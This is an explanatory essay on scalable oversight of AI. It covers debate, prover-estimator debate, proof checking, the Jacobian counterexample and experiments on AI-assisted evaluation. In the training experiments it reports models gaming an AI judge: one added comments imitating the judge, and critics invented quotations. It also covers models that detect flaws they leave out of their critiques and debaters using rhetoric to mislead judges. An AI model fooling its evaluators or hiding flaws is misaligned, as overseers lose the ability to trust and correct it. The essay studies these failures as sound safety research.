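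As a remedy, Leike wanted every highly capable AI to have some chance of human supervision at any time, including after its release. He also wanted people to be able to trace a verdict back to their own judgements. At the bank, an engineer who relies on an AI reviewer would sometimes check each part of one of its reports separately, perhaps with help from simpler assistants whose work she has also checked. These checks would have a fair chance of catching an overseer that had begun to fail.

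This is a good answer for tasks that people can judge with help. Wentworth's argument starts from tasks that people can't judge even with help, so he and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the papers on debate and amplification, disagree mainly about how many important tasks are of that kind. Wentworth described the disagreement similarly in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He guessed that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, and said that adding this one assumption to his own view of AI would make it mostly match Christiano's.

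### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 an AI gave an answer that is an excellent example of help people can check. It was about the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebra concerning polynomial maps. These maps take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed close to a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed, so no two points land in the same place.

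Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this is false. As Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) reports, he had found a counterexample with the company's Fable 5 model. The map turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three new numbers:

- *u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
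- *w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which can be checked with some algebra by hand or in a moment on a computer. After that, one only has to check that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

At the middle point, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. Then *u* is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The three parts of *v* are −12/8, 39/8 and −27/8, which add up to 0, and *w* is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. Checking the other two points takes no longer.

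Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the check "an extremely quick verification" and thought nobody was likely to find such a map by brute force. About 1,300 coefficients in the determinant must be zero, and each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. People could be certain that the answer was right before they understood why. Tao later worked out a more geometric explanation, but one step still looked like a miracle to him.

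Nobody needed to trust Fable for any of this, because the first person to do the arithmetic would have discovered a false map, even if a malicious AI had offered it.

The check was easy because mathematicians had stated the question precisely long before, and because a counterexample is a single thing that anyone can test. A bug report can be tested in the same way. In Leike's example from the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI names an input on which the code goes wrong, and the engineer can try it. But "this change is safe" is a claim about every input, and most of what people want to know about a powerful AI is equally general.

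### Proofs, and what they prove

A mathematical proof can settle a claim about every case. Leike's example of a safe and useful AI was a theorem-proving engine, which takes a statement in a formal language and returns a proof or a counterexample. An ordinary program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the ones before. Even if the AI is devious, a false proof will pass only if the checker has a fault.

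Mathematicians used such programs to check the Jacobian counterexample straight away. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it with the proof assistant Isabelle, and other people published checks in Lean, a similar system, on the day of the announcement.

The proof checker can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the bank wants proof that no customer ever pays the same bill twice. An AI writes this as "no two transfers have the same payment number" and proves it. But when a customer clicks the button twice, the software creates two payment numbers, so the customer pays twice even though the proof is valid.

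Somebody therefore has to read the statement and think about what it leaves out, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. For a large program, though, a full statement of what the program should do can take about as long to write as the program. For alignment, nobody knows how to write "this AI will do what its users intend" in a formal language. Proof checkers can make the mathematical parts of alignment research trustworthy and help with software security, as Leike suggested, but people still have to judge whether the mathematics describes the AI they are worried about.

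### Yudkowsky's claim that no checkable output is powerful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, and the 30th is about checking what an AGI produces. Yudkowsky thinks somebody will need to use an AGI for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He uses the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, only to illustrate how much power such an act would take, and doesn't recommend doing it.

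Yudkowsky argues that because people can't carry out a pivotal act today, an AGI's plan for one would have to use something it knows and they don't. They then couldn't work out from their own knowledge where the plan leads. If they could follow all its effects in advance, he says, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that no "pivotal output of an AGI" is both "humanly checkable" and safe to use to save the world once people have checked it.

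Elsewhere in the list, he gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. They still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics they have never heard of. He adds that an AI can also choose what to show people in order to deceive them.

The Jacobian counterexample refutes one version of this argument, that people can't check an answer they couldn't find themselves. People had failed to find the counterexample, but once Fable found it, they could check it completely. A plan is harder to check than a polynomial map because it has effects in the world. Engineers handle this problem with tests. Someone who couldn't design a computer chip can run programs on one and see whether the answers are right. A pivotal act would not allow many test runs, so Yudkowsky's argument still applies to plans that are new,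 powerful and impossible to undo.

Yudkowsky also asks for more than people need. They can use a plan safely without foreseeing every result, as long as they can rule out the disastrous ones. A proof that a program can't send data over the network would rule out some disasters even if nobody understood what else the program did. But people probably couldn't rule out enough disasters to make a plan on the scale of his safe.

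Under OpenAI's plan, people would ask the AI for research rather than a pivotal act. The research might produce a theorem, a tool for looking inside a neural network, or a training method that people can try on small models. People can study each of these before they depend on it. Yudkowsky could reply that this only delays the problem, since the research will eventually lead to a recommendation to run a particular powerful system, and nobody can check all the consequences of doing that. This seems right about the final decision. But people who had spent years checking the research behind the recommendation would be in a much better position than people who had to take a finished plan on trust.

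### Can an ignorant client judge an expert?

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares people who hand alignment research to an AI with a client who doesn't know enough to see that the work has failed. Such a client would also struggle to choose a good expert. The essay quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham as saying that if you aren't a hacker, you can't tell who the good hackers are. When people train an AI on their own judgements, they are choosing which kind of expert it becomes. If they can't tell good alignment research from research that merely sounds good, they will reward both.

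Wentworth gives an example of how an AI's answer can mislead people without any deception. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question on the internet. A colleague looks inside the model and correctly confirms that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss then trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is any good. Wentworth thought that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expected the real ones to be subtler.

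Better software might prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth gives the example of an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots kept pulling up the wheels as they came in to land. Putting a little rubber wheel on one lever fixed the problem, but the person who added it knew what mistake the pilots were making. Wentworth argues that someone would likewise have to understand alignment before they could design an equivalent warning for alignment researchers.

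Readers objected that people outsource work they don't understand all the time, and that most of the modern economy depends on it. The head of a phone company may be unable to design any part of a phone, but can tell whether it makes calls. A government that can't invent a vaccine can run a trial to see whether one works.

Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually works for other reasons. Often the buyer could have done the job, or the product is so standard that other experts would notice if someone did it badly. Patients are poor judges of medicine, for instance, but doctors have some idea of what other doctors should be doing. He contrasted this with his uncle, who hired someone to write a customer-tracking app for his septic business and ended up with a mess.

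The story supports both sides, because the uncle noticed that his app was slow and full of bugs even though he couldn't pick a good programmer. But he saw those faults every day, and he could complain or stop using the app. A flaw in an argument that a future AI is safe might not show up until someone builds the AI.

Wentworth's point about doctors suggests that alignment research needs a community of experts who can recognise good work. Leike gave some reason to doubt that one exists when he wrote that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. His solution was to prefer projects with measurable results, such as how much time and effort it takes to make a model misbehave. This approach is sensible for those projects, but it leaves out much of what Wentworth considers the hard part.

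Leike also argued, as a reviewer of Wentworth's essay later did, that if people couldn't recognise a solution to alignment when they saw one, a human researcher who found it would be unable to convince anybody. This is true, and it means that human researchers face much of the same difficulty, but it doesn't make the difficulty any smaller. Human research does have the advantage that people learn by doing it, so a group that leaves all the research to an AI may slowly get worse at checking the AI's work.

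### What an AI knows but can't explain

An AI may also be right for reasons it can't put into words. Leike discusses an AI that designs a new drug and predicts very well how drugs affect the body, but can't explain its predictions. People could test the drug on volunteers, but a trial might miss side effects that take decades to appear. Another AI of similar ability also couldn't tell them, in terms they could follow, whether the drug was safe. Researchers call the problem of drawing out such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

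Leike again answers with the discard rule. He imagines an AI writing code that works only if a certain large number is prime. The AI has a reliable hunch that it is, but offers no evidence. An assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and people throw the code away. They do so whether the hunch was correct or the AI was trying to sneak in a bug, so they are safe either way.

They give up some good code to do this. Leike calls this kind of sacrifice for safety an "alignment tax", and he thought that even a large one might be acceptable for an AI that does alignment research, because it doesn't have to compete in a market. He also hoped that better tools would let people read an AI's knowledge directly. As evidence that the problem was small, he noted that when the models of 2022 were asked about flaws in their answers, they left out few of the ones they could recognise, although this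 gap did not shrink in larger models.

The rule of ignoring claims that people can't evaluate makes most sense for reassurances. People lose little by ignoring an AI's unsupported claim that its successor is safe, but they would be foolish to dismiss a warning that the successor is dangerous just because they can't evaluate it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An AI can also offer so much support for a claim that nobody can find what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update* (2020), which reports tests of debate with people playing the two AIs. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as what happens to a ball on a string, before judges who knew less than they did. By changing the rules, Barnes and Christiano prevented several dishonest tactics, but they could not prevent this one, which they called the obfuscated argument.

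A dishonest debater starts with an answer that may be false. They choose a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the smaller claim supports the answer, and defend that claim in the same way with further claims. After many rounds they have a large argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and even they don't know where. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake.

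In the standard example, two debaters argue over whether *N*, the product of two very large primes, is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless says that *N* is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to narrow down where the factors are, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers this large. If the honest debater picks one of the claims at random, the dishonest debater splits its range in two and repeats the argument.

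If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. The other 98% of the time, she sees 20 correct steps, just as she would if the whole argument were sound.

Leike pointed out that the prime number example is easy to deal with, since someone can explain the quick test to the judge. Barnes and Christiano had said that it was only an illustration. They were more worried about questions on which an expert is rightly confident because of long experience. The expert may have no short argument that a layperson could follow, and even the expert may be unable to find a mistake in the long argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that an AI's short piece of reasoning can become impossibly long when spelled out in steps that a person can judge.

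Under the discard rule, people would reject every long argument they can't fully check. This would protect them from obfuscated arguments, but they would also lose the honest ones that look the same.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and judges whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover scores points for getting the direction of the estimator's errors right, with more points for bigger errors.

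Suppose the prover has split a false argument into ten claims, one of which is wrong, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the figure is off by about one point. The prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

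The main theorem guarantees a certain average score to a prover that answers honestly and can give an argument of the right kind, whatever the estimator does. It also states that, for any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator with limited extra computing power can keep the prover's average score low if the prover's answers are often wrong. So in a certain kind of equilibrium, where the estimator adapts to the prover, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

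An argument "of the right kind" must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of changing. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of the studies show this has a *ρ* of 4. If an argument has ten parts and fails when any one of them does, *ρ* is 10.

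Whether the method saves any work depends on *ρ*. An argument that splits into ten parts at each of three levels ends in 1,000 claims. The number of debates that training needs before it gives a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ*³. Training therefore needs about 64 debates when *ρ* is 4, but about 1,000 when *ρ* is 10, at which point one might as well check every claim.

The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every question in its argument, and that the human verdicts at the end are right. It guarantees correct incentives on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. The "limited" extra computing power could also be large, because the bound contains a factor of 8 to the power of the number of parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the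 right answers, so training would have to find the estimator in some other way.

The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

In a comment under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of their work, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She wrote that anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had posed was how to recognise the honest ones. Unlike ignoring them all, the new method accepts honest arguments that are stable, but it rejects honest arguments that are unstable, as many mathematical proofs are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker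 and debating the rest.

Researchers have tried to train AIs this way at least once. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had copies of a small, one-billion-parameter model debate questions about long reading passages as prover and estimator. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed no information, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theory and what training produces, and they deny that the model's small size fully explains the failure. But before training, their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so it is hard to know how much of the failure was due to the method and how much to the model.

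## What experiments show about AI-assisted evaluation

OpenAI's plan relies on people judging an AI's work better when another AI helps them. Researchers can test this by choosing tasks whose answers they know, giving some people an AI's help while others work alone, and comparing how often each group is right. Since 2022 they have run such tests on summaries, code, legal questions, fact-checking and detective stories.

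People often judge better with an AI's help than without it, but they can still do worse than the AI alone. How much the improvement matters therefore depends on which comparison is used.

### Critiques of summaries

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues gave people a story or article and a short summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to find as many flaws in the summary as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. This group found about 50% more flaws than the people who worked alone, and took only slightly longer. The biggest increase was in minor flaws.

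To check whether people given AI critiques were simply accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had some writers hide a misleading flaw in their summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers considered 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted group's, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

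This is a clear benefit, but people with AI help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and the task was easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the study, says that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and that finding the limits of AI help would require much harder tasks.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

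A critique can help only with the flaws it mentions. Saunders and colleagues asked whether their models could detect flaws that the models' critiques left out. They had trained each model both to estimate whether an answer was flawed (discrimination) and to describe a flaw (critique). A model might, for example, give a summary a 90% chance of being flawed but criticize only a clumsy phrase. Someone who read that critique would probably accept the summary.

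"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" measures the discriminator-critique gap by having a model write two answers to the same question and picking the better one in two ways. The first uses the model's own estimate of whether each answer is flawed. The second uses the model's critiques, with a person deciding whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. The gap is the difference in quality between the answers the two methods pick. If the estimates lead to better answers than the critiques do, the model is detecting something that it doesn't put into words.

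Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. The gap for summaries stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. For addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the estimates.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike describes this small gap as encouraging. A large gap would have meant that models can detect many flaws they don't report even when asked. His team then looked for a clearer case of the problem, using toy tasks and a set of purpose-built programs, but struggled to find one.

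He was still worried because the gap between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it reports didn't shrink. Larger models write better critiques, but these results give no sign that a large enough model would report everything it detects. A small gap does little harm when people can find the remaining flaws themselves, as they usually can in a summary. But if a far more capable model fails to mention a flaw, it may be one that nobody else can find.

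The gap is a rough measure. A model might recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that the summary is flawed without knowing where, which would make the gap look larger than it is. On the other hand, these models had only learned to imitate human examples, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding a flaw. The gap also excludes every flaw that the model can't detect.

### Code critics and debates in 2024

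The experiments of 2024 used models that developers have since replaced, so their exact scores matter less now than the patterns they found.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described them. CriticGPT found far more of these bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

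CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues therefore tried having human reviewers edit CriticGPT's critiques. These human-AI teams reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone and found about as many real ones. Reviewers often deleted comments but less often added their own.

So the reviewers mainly removed false alarms and did little about the bugs CriticGPT had missed, which are the failures that matter for Wentworth's argument. The programs were also short. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that span many parts of a large program, as bugs in the 6,000-line change to the bank's payment software might.

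Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Two AIs argued for different answers and could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI that argued for one of the answers, and 60% without help. The figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

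Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, this made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate when a single AI advised the judge. This is good evidence for the idea behind debate, that a persuasive liar does less harm when an equally persuasive opponent can reply. But the judges lacked only the text of a story, which anyone could have read in an hour, whereas a person supervising a much more capable AI may have all the information and still not understand it.

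*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including some where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Debate led to better verdicts than a single adviser on every task, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it was easy to beat. A harder test is whether judges do better after a debate than when answering alone. They did when they couldn't see a text that the debaters could, but on the other tasks debate helped only a little or not at all.

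In another part of the study, the single adviser chose which answer to defend. The judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. After a debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice.

### Debate with newer models

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups judged more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from one AI. The benefit was greatest for people with mainstream views, who presumably needed less correction.

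*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than those of 2024. Across several experiments, 507 people judged claims about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. About half began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate, and chose again.

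Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single AI, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the percentages come from only 92 people, 53 of whom were right at the end. If all 92 had tossed a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started, by chance, ten points below the other group, and people who have guessed badly tend to do better if they guess again. The result is still in the same direction as the earlier ones, and weighting the votes of several judges by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. But the result doesn't show that one person who reads a debate can reliably find the truth.

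Carro and colleagues also looked at confidence, which matters for Leike's discard rule because people have to know when they haven't really checked something. Among judges who had read a debate, 61% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. People therefore have some sense of when they are right, but if a developer kept only the most confident quarter or so of these verdicts, one in four of those would still be wrong.

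AI judges gained less from debate than human judges did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but made no significant difference to three other large commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company with too much to review might replace the human judge with a cheaper AI, which could lose the benefit of the debate.

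### Rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can outweigh the advantage debate is supposed to give true claims. They showed 369 people debates about short detective mysteries, in which two AIs had the same facts but one accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, either the side with the right answer or the side with the wrong one presented its case in a way the researchers had designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgement.

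The rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was using it, and they were less likely to choose that side than the other participants were (48% against 63%). Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four mysteries, and the speaking order never changed within a mystery, so differences between the mysteries may explain some of that gap.

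An effect of 8.6 points would matter a great deal in training, where a model gets a reward for every debate it wins. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rhetoric had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. The researchers also told the debaters to use these methods, so the study doesn't show whether AIs would learn them from training.

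### Training against a judge

There is reason to think they might. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can reward a model for answers that are convincing but wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite that finding and study the same problem with an AI as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

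Researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

In the ordinary version of the training, the judge read each solution and gave a verdict. The model's score kept rising, but its answers eventually became less accurate. It had learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic. A third of the way through training, these imitations appeared in about 90% of its solutions.

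In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against each solution and earned points when the judge rejected it. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not fall. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% in the ordinary version and 77.3% when trained directly on the right answers.

The sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training and need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long. This result is the best experimental support so far for using debate as OpenAI proposed, because it tests debate for training an AI and not only for advising a judge.

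This result took some care to get. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer ones. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a set length, testing limits of up to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debaters will learn to fool the judge. With a weaker judge, the critic began to make up quotations from the solutions it was attacking. Letting the model reply to the critic in a further round kept the judge more accurate, though the model's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

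Another experiment rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones itself. This difference resembles the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them.

Other results are less favourable. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model's answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

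### People who would do better to accept the AI's answer

In most of the debate experiments, the researchers assigned the AIs their positions, so a judge couldn't do well just by trusting one of them. In ordinary work, people usually get one answer from an AI that is right most of the time. People are useful as overseers only if they improve on that answer.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than the model did alone and better than they did by themselves.

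Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got the opposite result. They asked 192 people two-choice questions about medicine, law and the invented language Lojban, and let them question GPT-3.5 about the answers. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75%, the model's own accuracy on those questions, by accepting everything it said.

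Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it didn't improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers by searching online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues then reanalyzed the data from Bowman's experiment. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from people who answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This sensible strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models would make this problem worse because they leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

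### Asking people only where they can help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way around this for fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly. The majority vote of ordinary paid raters was right on 80.6%, so letting them overrule the AI everywhere would have lowered accuracy.

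But the AI made mistakes more often when it was less confident. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. When people judged those 280 and the AI judged the others, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people could see the web pages and quotations the AI had found.

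Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better on the sentences it had judged correctly and worse on the ones it had got wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79% of the time, instead of 71%, on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did no worse on the others. A short debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts had no clear effect.

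The best kind of help also changed over time. After more practice, the raters' individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a difference after that, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

Results from legal work are a little more encouraging about people's ability to resist bad advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) looks at cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant checked the filings faster and more accurately. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes.

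Jain and colleagues' method has a weakness that matters for Wentworth's argument. At 91.3% accuracy, the combined system gets about 167 sentences wrong. Only about 43 of those are among the 280 that people checked. The AI was confident about the other 124 or so, and no person looked at them. If a company used this method to review its own AI's answers, no one would have a chance to notice about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes.

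### What happens without the answers

Jain and colleagues could count those mistakes because they had a reliable set of answers. The other researchers also had answers to check against: a list of planted bugs, the name of the culprit or the solution to a mathematics problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, explains why relying on known answers is hard to avoid. People need scalable oversight for tasks they struggle to evaluate, so they also struggle to verify that an oversight method works on those tasks.

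The experiments measure whether AI assistance improves the judgement of people who don't know the answer. Judges in real oversight are in much the same position, but in the experiments somebody else knows the answers and can check the judges' work. Jain and colleagues used the known answers to decide how confident the AI had to be before they accepted its verdict, and to find that quotations helped people more than reasoning did. Without those answers, they might well have chosen to show people everything.

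These experiments can't directly test Wentworth's step 2, that nobody notices when the overseer fails, because the researchers designed them so that they would notice. But they can show what a failure would look like to someone without the answers. In the ordinary version of the mathematics training, that person would have seen the model's score go up and the judge approve more and more of its solutions, which would have looked like progress even though the model was getting worse.

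Some failures would still have been visible. The critic won almost every debate, which was an obvious sign of trouble, and anyone who read the solutions would have noticed the comments imitating the judge. A developer can also test an overseer on problems with known answers before using it on alignment research, but must then assume that an overseer that does well on mathematics will do well on research that nobody can grade. Kenton and colleagues say that whether this assumption holds is the most critical question their work leaves open.

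## Whether several unreliable overseers make a reliable one

A developer who can't rely on one AI overseer might use several and hope they don't all fail at once. Some engineers who commented on *Godzilla Strategies* thought Wentworth had overlooked how often this works. Servers store extra bits alongside their data so the hardware can correct a 0 that has flipped to a 1. In some safety-critical machines, three computers run the same program, and the machine acts only if all three agree. Most microprocessors contain a watchdog, a small second processor that restarts the main one when it stops responding. One commenter replaced "AI" with "computer" in Wentworth's argument and called the result obviously wrong.

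The same commenter calculated the remaining risk by multiplying the chance that the main AI fails by the chance that its checker misses the failure, and added that the two probabilities "can be related in some way, but they don't have to be". The disagreement with Wentworth is mostly about how closely related they are.

### Von Neumann's reliable machine

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out when redundancy improves reliability. Suppose three copies of a circuit do the same calculation, each independently giving the wrong output with probability *η*, and a voter passes on the majority output. This output is wrong with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³, which is 2.8% when *η* is 10%.

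But the voter is an unreliable part too. If it reverses the result with probability *ε*, the chance of a wrong output is

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

With an *ε* of 1%, one vote reduces the error from 10% to about 3.7%. Tripling the whole arrangement and voting again reduces it further, but never below about 1%, because the last voter can still fail. If *ε* is more than one in six, repeated voting eventually leaves the output no better than a coin toss.

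Von Neumann avoided depending on a single final voter by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. The machine's answer is whatever the great majority of wires in the bundle show, so no single faulty part can change it. For parts that fail once in 200 operations, he estimated that bundles of 1,000 wires would give a wrong answer about 3% of the time, and bundles of 10,000 less than once in a billion. A machine can therefore be far more reliable than its parts, though it may need an enormous number of them.

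Von Neumann's result requires parts that fail rarely enough and independently. He had to design for independence by shuffling the wires between stages so that errors wouldn't become correlated. Engineers must also know what each part is supposed to output, or they can't tell which parts are faulty. An AI overseer that misses 10% of dangerous changes to a bank's software may well fail rarely enough. It is much less clear that several such overseers would fail independently, or that anyone could tell what the right verdict was on a plan for aligning a more powerful AI.

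### Does alignment need a theory of faults?

Wentworth answered the engineers that people understand faulty memory extremely well, thanks to Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming. Hamming's method adds check bits to the data, each of which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When a bit flips, the check fails for every group that contains it, and the combination of failed checks identifies the bit. For 64 bits of data, eight check bits are enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Doubling the data requires only one more check bit. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about having one AI oversee another if alignment had a theory that solid.

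A stored bit can be wrong in only one way, but nobody has a list of the ways a plan for a safe AI can be wrong. Still, Wentworth asks for more than engineers usually have. Data centre operators learn how often disks fail largely by counting failed disks, and then keep enough copies of the data. The bank could similarly count the flaws its AI reviewers miss, at least those that somebody eventually finds, but counting doesn't help with a kind of failure that has never happened before.

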